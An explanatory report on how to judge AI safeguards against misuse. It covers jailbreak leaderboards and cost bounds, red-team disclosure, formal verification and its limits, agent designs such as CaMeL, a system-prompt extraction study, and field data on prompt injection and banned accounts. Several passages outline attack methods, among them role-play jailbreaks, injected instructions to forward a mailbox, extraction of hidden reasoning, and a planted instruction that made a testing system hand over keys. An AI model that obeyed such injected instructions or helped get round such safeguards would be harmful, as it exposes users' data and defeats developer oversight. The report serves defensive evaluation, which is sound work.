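| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Expert guidance helped more than the counts show, because the expert had half as many tries. The share of combinations that were universal rose from 6.3% with random search to 77% with expert guidance on Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to any particular model, and mostly left out building blocks that don't work. A skilled attacker would therefore pay much less than the prices for random search.

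For the two weaker models, the average cost is the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That doesn't work for a search that found none, so Timm and colleagues use the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is universal, then at 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are. An attacker drawing combinations at random would therefore have to test more than 333 on average before finding one. In general,

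$$\text{expected cost} > \text{cost of testing one combination} \times \frac{\text{combinations tested}}{3}.$$

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least about $14,200, and note that the true cost could be unlimited because there may be none to find. This lower bound depends on the size of the search as well as on the safeguard. If they had tested ten times as many combinations and still found nothing, the bound would be ten times as high for the same model.

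Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 figure for every model and domain in which random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 on biology. But their averages imply that the whole random search on Grok cost about $3,650 (63 times $58). By the formula above, a search that finds nothing supports a bound of about a third of its cost, so $14,200 looks much too high for Grok on biology. It is safer to read the figure as a sign that the search found nothing than as the price of breaking any particular model.

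Another weakness in the biology results is that human checks found the automated graders had missed a third of the real successes. A jailbreak that worked on every biology request would therefore score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold, although ten combinations did clear it on the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, incorrectly describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The full report records no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 on biology from either search.

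The test's most important limit is that every attack was static. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out adaptive attacks because they would have been too expensive to run at this scale, and they add that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist a wide range of known tricks, but no evidence that they resist a fully adaptive attacker. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, only days after its release, and the institute's experts had broken GPT-5.6 in every earlier round. OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks those experts reported, so the two results are compatible, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

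FAR.AI respects this limit in how it uses the test. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a model to resist known and easily found jailbreaks, using defences that other developers already run in their products. A model that fails can be broken with public methods that competitors already block, but passing does not certify anything. The leaderboard is therefore most useful for spotting weak models. These matter to everyone because an attacker refused by one company can go to another. If Grok can give the same help as Claude, getting that help costs closer to $58 than to $14,200.

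### What a red-team report has to disclose

A figure in hours or dollars depends so heavily on how people ran the test that a reader can't use it without the details. A red-team report should therefore state:

- Who attacked the system, and who employed them. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
- How skilled the attackers were, and what they stood to gain. "183 participants" could mean 183 specialists or 183 curious beginners.
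- How many hours they spent, including the hours of people who found nothing, and how many queries and how much computing they used. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), one test plots results against the attacker's budget, and a model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. (That test covers the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in production.)
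- What access they had. When the UK institute attacked its biological safeguards, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed and the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some of its enforcement. An outsider with the same skills would probably need longer.
- When they stopped. A team that stops at its first success, a bounty that closes on a set date and a fixed list of 1,500 attacks will produce different numbers for the same safeguard. Anthropic's first bounty paid out once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to go further.
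- What they broke, including partial successes and any failure that the developer blames on a bug or on the grader.
- What the developer changed afterwards.
- Whether anyone attacked the changed system again, with new attacks as well as the old ones.

Once a developer has fixed a particular jailbreak, repeating it is a static test, and a pass shows only that the fix works on that one attack. After red-teamers broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI has since changed, and the institute had no comparable figure for the updated one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it repeated the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers, which is the right combination.

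Developers have a fair reason to keep some of this private, because a detailed account of a jailbreak helps the next attacker. For that reason, OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on the GPT-5.6 safeguards. But developers can publish every item on the list without revealing the attack. FAR.AI removed the working details from its report and offers the full version on request to governments, AI developers and established security researchers, who can check that the jailbreaks were real.

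## The case for proof: formal verification and limits built into the system

A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including attacks that nobody has thought of, whereas even a thorough red-team report covers only the attacks that somebody tried. People who favour proof argue for proving every property that can be proved and reserving testing for the rest. In the notation used earlier, a proof puts an upper bound on the maximum of $h(p)$, which no search for working prompts can do.

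Researchers can get such a proof either by analysing the model itself, which they have done mostly with image classifiers, or by proving something about the ordinary software around it.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, wanted to escape the cycle in which researchers publish image defences and others break them. Their method turns any image classifier $f$ into a new classifier $g$ that comes with a guarantee. To label a picture $x$, the program makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs $f$ on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change, so the noisy copies of an altered picture are statistically almost the same as those of the original, and the vote can shift only a little. Cohen and colleagues worked out the largest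 possible shift. They proved that $g$ gives the same label to every picture at a distance of less than $R$ from $x$, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability that it gives the runner-up. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their colour values.

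Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $f$ labels 90% of noisy copies "swan" and 10% "goose". Then $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64. Within that distance, an attacker could change a single colour value by 64% of its range, or 1,000 values by about 5 steps each on the scale from 0 to 255. But an ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values, and an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by less than half a step. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the usual threat model for ImageNet, which allows changes of up to 4 steps on every pixel.

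The program estimates $p_A$ because nobody can compute it exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to put a lower limit on $p_A$, then set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$. This left at most a 0.1% chance that the program would report too large a radius. The calculation is similar to the rule of three, which fails for benchmarks because attackers don't draw their prompts the way testers do. It works here because the system draws the noise itself, so a sample can support a claim about the average over that noise, and the theorem connects that average to the worst picture within $R$.

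The guarantee is expensive. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and the noise makes the classifier less accurate even when nobody is attacking it:

| Radius | Correct label, certified | Correct label, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

### Exact verifiers

Other programs, called verifiers, try to prove properties of the original network. A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, such as "every picture in this set gets the label *swan*". It either proves the property or finds an input that violates it (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

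The simplest method tracks the range of each value through the network. Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer outputs $y_1 + y_2$, the method gives a range of −4 to 4. But that sum equals $2x_1$, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. The method therefore can't prove that the output stays below 3, even though it does.

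Better methods track how each value depends on the inputs. If the range is still too wide, the verifier splits the set of inputs into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a leading verifier that can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. A complete verifier continues splitting until it has an answer or runs out of time. For common types of network, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially.

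An annual competition shows what these programs can now do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same program won the year before.

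The networks are small by current standards. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet tasks, which appeared in both years, use image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The 2026 tasks also included a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the tasks using it let the attacker change only one pixel. Outside the competition, *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) applied α,β-CROWN to image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. By comparison, Qwen3-4B, one of the small language models in the prompt-injection tests, has about 4 billion.

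Language models also use the transformer design, which is harder to verify. One set of competition tasks includes two transformers that their designers deliberately kept shallow and narrow, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. These models label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Even with models this small, the tasks let the attacker change each pixel by at most one brightness step.

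Networks that are easy to verify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that uses some of the best current methods for making networks provably robust. With attacks limited to the usual 8 steps per pixel, a verifier could prove that it labels 35.5% of test pictures correctly under any attack. It labels 57.2% correctly with no attack. The best adversarially trained model on RobustBench scores 75.3% under attack and 93.6% without. A better attack could reduce the 75.3%, but not the 35.5% if the proof is right. Most users would still do better with the second model, unless they expect somebody to find an attack that more than halves its score.

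Verifiers also have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winner gave one wrong or incomplete answer, the program in fourth place gave 94, and a newcomer with a last-minute bug gave 955. When two programs give conflicting results, the organisers accept a reported violation if the program that found it can produce a valid example. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other program finds the violation. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

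Building these tools is quickly becoming less work. Two researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in 2026 with 3,108 tasks settled and no recorded errors.

### The Shadow Attack

A certificate can be valid and still fail to protect against an attack. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked randomized smoothing with changes far larger than the certified radius $R$. Their Shadow Attack keeps these changes smooth, mostly lightening or darkening areas of the picture without shifting the colours, so the result still looks natural. It also searches for a picture whose noisy copies nearly all get the same wrong label. The classifier then returns that label with a certificate, and in one example it certified a black swan as a hook.

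The altered picture's certificate is valid, because no picture within the radius gets a different label. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the label is right or that the picture is unaltered. On CIFAR-10, with $\sigma$ at 0.5, the average radius was 0.65 for attacked pictures and 0.47 for genuine ones, so a user can't take a large radius as a sign that a picture is genuine.

The attack did less well on ImageNet. Ghiasi and colleagues say their attacked pictures got larger radii than natural ones on average, but their ImageNet results show this only at the lowest noise level, and by very little (0.31 against 0.30). At $\sigma = 0.5$, the attacked pictures averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet to save computing time, so a fuller search might have done better.

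This attack doesn't refute the certificate, because the attacker went outside the limits stated in the threat model. But those limits describe real attackers poorly. Someone who wants a classifier to mistake a swan for a hook cares whether people notice the change, and has no reason to keep the sum of squared differences below 0.64. Researchers chose that measure largely because they could prove things about it.

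### Limits on what an agent can do

Developers of AI agents can use ordinary code to restrict which actions an agent takes, even if a prompt injection has completely compromised the model. They don't need to prove anything about the model to do this.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of using one model for trusted instructions and another for untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in Priya's latest email.

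1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, fetch the minutes, send them.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. This model can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches a label to every value that records where the value came from and what the agent may do with it.
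4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a set of policies. One policy might forbid sending an internal document to an address from an outside email unless the user approves.

If the email also contains hidden instructions to forward the whole mailbox, the planning model never receives them, and the program has no step that forwards a mailbox. As long as the interpreter works correctly, no text in the email can add a step to the program. Defences that train or remind a model to ignore injections can't guarantee this, because they depend on the model actually ignoring them.

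An injection can still change the value that the second model returns. The attacker could substitute their own address for Priya's and would then receive the minutes unless somebody had written a policy to stop it. For some tasks, no policy about data flow would help. If the user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, an injection in one review can make the summary false without sending data anywhere it shouldn't go. CaMeL also treats the user as fully trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

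The design also makes the system somewhat less useful and slower. A request such as "do whatever is on the list in this email" is hard to carry out when the planning model can't read the list. The developer can refuse such tasks or let the email influence the plan, which brings back the original weakness. *ToolFence* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo and finds CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight filters. CaMeL's plans in that test were typically longer than an ordinary choice of tool.

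Newer work addresses some of these gaps. CaMeL checks its policies only at each tool call, so it may not catch a forbidden step until halfway through a task. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that a program can check a plan before it runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers systems with several agents, where an injection that an attacker plants in a database can pass from one agent to another. A guarantee about one agent's plan doesn't automatically extend to the next agent. ToolFence uses finer rules about which actions an agent may take, but its evaluation relies on existing benchmarks.

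### A secret that a filter can check

The strongest published result for defenses that run as code outside the model comes from the April 2026 study *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The study placed three secrets, including a login token, in a model's system prompt and used an automated attacker to try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, building on attempts that had partly worked.

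Five defences that looked fairly strong after 25 rounds later gave way almost completely. A filter on the user's messages lasted 39 rounds, and security rules in the system prompt lasted 49. The most durable of the five, which repeated the rules at the start and end of the prompt, lasted 277. The only set-ups that never leaked were the two with an output filter, a few lines of code that block any reply containing text from the system prompt. The study reports zero leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000, so the lower figure may be the count for each set-up.)

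The zero is almost no evidence that the secrets were safe from attackers. The scoring program counted a leak only if the reply contained, word for word, a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt, and the filter had already blocked nearly all such replies. If the model had given away a secret in a simple code, the reply would have passed the filter and the test would still have recorded no leak. The result was therefore about equally probable whether or not attackers could learn the secrets. The study acknowledges that both the filter and the scoring program miss paraphrased and encoded leaks. Most of its authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the study recommends the company's tools.

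The researchers also tested all the defences together without the output filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10. Leaking a single secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out word for word. The study concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but this combination broke only if leaking a phrase from the instructions counts as a break.

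If every reply has to pass through the filter, no reply containing that exact string will reach the user, whatever the attacker says to the model. Anyone can establish this guarantee by reading the code, without running 15,000 attacks. The study also recommends a better solution, which is to keep secrets out of the prompt, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

### Why harmful advice is harder to define

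Nobody has written a definition of harmful help that a verifier could use. A short program can check whether a reply contains a particular string, but whether the reply contains harmful advice depends on what it means, what the reader already knows and what else they have asked. The same paragraph about a toxin could help a nurse or a poisoner, and ten answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together.

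One example is safeNLP, a set of tasks in the 2026 verification competition. One of its two datasets concerns harmful advice from medical chatbots. Its designers took a sentence, generated many variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variation into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in a 30-dimensional space. They drew the smallest box that contained all the points. The verifier then had to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters would give every point in the box the right label.

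Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into points. An attacker who finds a new wording that lands outside the box has done what the Shadow Attack did. The box also depends on which variations somebody thought to list, and proof was meant to remove that limitation.

Böhme describes this as a general problem in software security. People have to turn a broad aim, such as confidentiality, into a precise property that a program can check, and an attacker can defeat the aim while leaving the property intact. His main example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code and showed that the system kept information confidential. Four years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that works out secrets from tiny differences in processor timing. The proof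 didn't cover timing, so it remained correct even though the system could leak secrets.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to entire AI systems. In proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", a system may act only after a verifier has proved that the action meets a formal safety specification, given a mathematical model of the world. Critics think the specification and the world model are the weak points, since an error in either can allow a harmful action even when the proof is correct.

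The history of software security mostly supports the critics. The seL4 proof left out processor timing, which is far simpler to model than a human body or an economy. Böhme also describes a study of two secure computing designs that came with proofs. Researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a way to attack the designs through each one. Writing the proofs faster wouldn't have closed these gaps. AI tools can increasingly write verifiers and might have written seL4's proof in a fraction of the time, but it would still have left out timing.

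Supporters have a stronger case with narrow systems. The verification competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and engineers have specified ten properties the networks should satisfy. People understand the motion of aircraft well enough for a proof of these properties to be meaningful. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether an answer about virology would help someone cause an epidemic.

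A failed guarantee can also be easier to repair than a failed test. Spectre exploited a specific gap in what the seL4 proof covered, although Böhme points out that closing it would mean covering every way timing can reveal a secret. By contrast, after a new jailbreak, a language model's developer often knows only that one more prompt works.

### Which claims people can prove today

People can currently prove claims about small numerical changes to a picture, about networks with up to a few million parameters and sometimes more, and about what ordinary code allows a model to do. They can't prove claims about the meaning of what a large language model writes. No existing method can prove the invented company's claim about nerve agents, for example, because that claim depends on which answers count as instructions and on how a very large model responds to every possible prompt.

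Some parts of the safeguard are ordinary code, though, and the company could prove that this code behaves as intended. It could prove that every reply passes through the output filter, that no failure elsewhere switches the filter off, and that the system sends no more of an answer once the filter has flagged it. Anthropic's 2025 prototype lacked the last property, and a bounty participant exploited the gap. Trying to prove that property would have exposed the flaw before anyone attacked it, although the classifier could still have missed other harmful answers.

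## The case for field data: incidents and misuse after release

Proofs and red-team reports describe what attackers could do to a safeguard, but people who favour field data argue that only real attacks show what attackers actually do. A safeguard is meant to reduce harm in use, and one that experts can break in a laboratory may still stop most of the people who would have done damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that anyone would use it to develop a biological weapon.

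Field data also reveal misuse that testers may not have thought to try. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps. Over two weeks, they talked to at least 25,000 people. The apps had promised these people that they would be talking to real humans. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme. A benchmark that scores one reply at a time would probably have passed nearly all of Claude's replies.

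### Where the records come from

The most detailed records are the threat-intelligence reports that AI developers publish. Investigators at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google look for misuse, ban the accounts responsible and write up selected cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists its sources as detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. The tools include programs that summarise large numbers of conversations to help Anthropic spot patterns, as well as classifiers. Google can also use evidence from its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations, including attacks that never involved Google's models.

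Public incident databases rely heavily on the press. The OECD entry *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) is an AI-written summary of an article about a Google report, and it covers attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026. Anyone counting entries would count all these attacks as one incident, and would count them again if they added Google's own reports.

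Software vulnerability records, such as the CVE list, assign an identifier to each publicly disclosed flaw in a product. They show that a flaw exists, whether or not an attacker has used it. They suit ordinary bugs better than jailbreaks, which often have no faulty line of code to fix. Ordinary bugs and break-ins still matter for AI products. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planted a credential stealer in several software projects, including LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting programs to AI models. But a count of such cases provides very little evidence of how well a model refuses harmful requests.

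Researchers have also begun to scan the web for prompt injections, which gives them a stated number of pages to divide by.

### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

The largest set of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

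Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. They chose the 832 accounts because there was enough detail about them, so the percentages describe well-documented cases, not everyone Anthropic banned. Anthropic's classifiers both help find the accounts and supply part of the risk score, so a change to the classifiers could raise the score even if attackers behaved the same way.

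The jailbreaks in these records are often simple. In one example from Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. The group says it saw no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. Attackers put more ingenuity into getting access, pooling accounts and using scripts that sign up for premium subscriptions and immediately cancel them. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* that by September Google was also describing thefts of access to paid AI services.

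A safeguard has to stop more than simple tricks. Attackers have no reason to try anything harder while simple tricks work, but some adapt when those tricks stop working. Anthropic hides most of Claude's raw reasoning so that competitors can't train their own models on it. One AI lab used the kind of adaptive attack that researchers run in laboratories against this safeguard. It sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would reveal the reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the lab built a larger campaign from the ones that worked.

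### Prompt injection on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then checked the matches with a partly automated process. About half of the matches (15,387 of 31,206) were real injections. In the web archive, about one page in 124,000 was affected.

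| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing the page's content | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

(Some injections had more than one aim.)

Many of these "attackers" are therefore website owners who don't want AI systems taking their content. Khodayari and colleagues also tested in 5,200 trials whether 13 models would follow the injected instructions. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

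Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google ran a similar scan on an archive of 2 to 3 billion pages a month. False alarms overwhelmed the real cases because so many research papers and security blogs quote injections to explain them. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding a 32% increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what Google found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

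Both scans looked for known attacks on public pages, so they would miss a careful attacker who used new techniques or private channels. An injection in an email or a private document will never appear in a web archive. Anthropic describes a case in which a Russian-speaking criminal put instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then gave the criminal the vendor's keys for several AI services. A follow-on campaign used similar techniques against about thirty AI companies in four days. The count of 13 data-stealing injections on the web therefore covers crude, public attempts and provides almost no evidence about how often targeted ones succeed.

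### Why a low count is weak evidence

The true number of misuse incidents is the number detected divided by the detection rate. If a developer detects 50 incidents of serious misuse in a year, there were 500 if it detects a tenth of all incidents and 100 if it detects half. Readers can't tell which is right from a report that gives only the 50.

Trends can mislead in the same way. If the developer raises its detection rate from 10% to 20% in a year when actual misuse falls from 500 incidents to 375, the number of incidents it detects and publishes rises from 50 to 75, a 50% increase despite a 25% drop in actual misuse.

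Even a complete count of successful attacks would not give a success rate without the number of attempts. A hundred successes could come from a thousand attempts or from a million, and a low count may mean that few people tried. Bug bounties can record the number of attempts, but a developer that sees only ordinary traffic has to guess which messages were attacks.

Developers are unlikely to miss incidents at random, because the system that blocks misuse is often also the one that detects it. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. The block led investigators to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform hid its traffic behind a service that keeps no record of conversations. If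 the classifier had missed the request, the investigators might never have looked. Failed attacks are therefore easier to find than successful ones, so known incidents can make a safeguard look more effective than it is.

This also limits claims that something hasn't happened. In February 2026, Google (2026) said it hadn't observed advanced state-linked hacking groups directly attacking leading AI models. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely Google was to notice such attacks.

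Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two networks of accounts. One campaigned against American data centres, and OpenAI linked the other to accounts that spread false claims about OpenAI. OpenAI gives no total for the accounts it banned or the attempts it saw, so a reader can't tell whether these two cases are a large or small share of the misuse.

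Some attackers respond to safeguards by switching to other models. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up when the safeguards got in the way. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Attackers who switch companies can lower one company's count of misuse incidents while raising another's.

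Some harms are too rare to have occurred yet. By the rule of three, five years without a catastrophe is compatible with a true rate of more than one every two years.

### What field data show better than tests

Field data are much better evidence on questions that don't require a count of incidents, such as how long misuse continues before anyone stops it. Anthropic describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. In another case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Red-team exercises often don't measure this time. For example, OpenAI switched off some of its enforcement for the UK AI Security Institute's testers.

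Field data can also show how long a fix holds. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, the operator returned within days. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier disruption. Anyone who includes account bans in the case for a safeguard should assume that determined attackers will get new accounts.

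Field data can also show that a safeguard changed what an attacker did. Zhipu's move away from Fable is good evidence of this, because the same attacker tried two models with different safeguards and said why it switched. In a less direct example, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with old, weak models, because the classifiers on stronger ones block such work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help. In both cases the safeguard moved the misuse to another model without ending it, which still reduces harm if that model is less capable.

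Anthropic's statement that it found no malicious hacking on Fable or the related Mythos models is weaker evidence, because Fable 5 launched only partway through the period and the statement covers only what Anthropic's investigators detected.

Legitimate users are easier to study than attackers because they have no reason to hide. In the month-long trial of Anthropic's newer classifiers, the classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic. Some of that traffic may have been real misuse, so they wrongly flagged at most 0.05%. Testing on invented harmless prompts could not give that figure as reliably.

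Real use also shows the limits of a filter. Anthropic found two researchers redesigning toxins and venoms, largely for stated medical purposes. Its classifier hardly interfered, as intended, because it exists to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably tell helpful work from harmful work in such areas, and that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users they have vetted.

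### Designs that would make field data stronger

The simplest improvement is to keep the detection method the same. Google repeated one scan on different months of web pages, so the 32% rise it found is better evidence of a trend than the rise in risk scores among Anthropic's banned accounts. A developer that has kept its records could similarly run its newest detector over those from before and after a safeguard change, though this would still miss attackers who use services without data retention.

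Anthropic has published one result that comes close to a proper count. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search had a stated period and scope, Anthropic could repeat it after a safeguard change and compare the numbers.

A staged rollout would provide even stronger evidence. Suppose a developer turns on a new filter for a random half of its accounts, monitors both groups in the same way, and finds 12 successful misuses in the filtered group and 30 in the other. If the monitoring catches a fifth of cases in each group, the true numbers are 60 and 150. If it catches half, they are 24 and 60. Either way, the filter has cut misuse by 60%, because the unknown detection rate cancels out. However, attackers with many accounts will shift towards their unfiltered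 accounts, which makes the filter look better than it is.

To estimate the detection rate, a developer can have staff or contractors carry out 100 realistic misuse campaigns without telling the monitoring team. If the team catches 20, the rate is about 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 13% to 29%. Detecting 50 real incidents would then suggest a total of about 170 to 380. This range is much narrower than a guess would give, but it holds only if the planted attackers hide as well as real ones. Contractors who use company accounts would be much easier to catch than a criminal with stolen keys.

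Two independent ways of finding cases can serve the same purpose. Suppose outside groups report 10 operations, and the developer's own tools had already found 4 of them. The tools then seem to catch about 40% of cases, so if they found 40 in all, the true number is around 100. Outsiders sometimes find what a developer has missed. For example, Anthropic first learned of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic from a tip by a group that investigates the Wagner mercenary company. But if outsiders and the developer's tools both tend to catch the most careless attackers, this method will underestimate the total.

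Mandatory reporting limits companies' ability to choose which cases they disclose. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. But companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and such a rule may discourage them from looking, since each discovery brings paperwork and bad publicity. Regulators could reduce the incentive not to look by also requiring companies to disclose how they search for misuse and what share of planted attacks they catch.

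## What counts as a break: demonstrations and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

A demonstration is often the first evidence buyers see for a safeguard. The vendor sends the system a few attacks, and the system stops them. It is reasonable to take this seriously, because the buyer watches the real product at work and can see how fast it runs and what a blocked user is told. The vendor knows the product best, so it can choose the attacks its customers are most likely to meet. A demonstration can also show that a product doesn't work at all.

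But the vendor chooses the examples. Suppose a filter stops only half of all attacks. If the buyer picks five attacks at random, the filter has a 3% chance of stopping them all, so a clean run would be fairly strong evidence against such a weak filter. If the vendor instead tries 20 attacks beforehand and shows the buyer five that failed, it has a more than 99% chance of finding five to show. The demonstration would look the same with a perfect filter, so the buyer learns almost nothing about attacks the vendor didn't choose. This can happen without dishonesty, since most people rehearse a demonstration and drop the parts that go wrong.

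Attackers choose their examples too, but a single break that others can repeat refutes the claim that nobody can get past a filter, even if the attacker left out many failed attempts. It may still show very little about harm. A screenshot of a forbidden answer doesn't show how long the attacker worked, whether the answer was correct, or whether a search engine would have given the same answer.

### Advertised claims and the Evolv case

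In the US, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before advertising it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this rule, judges what is reasonable by the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect. A company that advertises test results must have those results.

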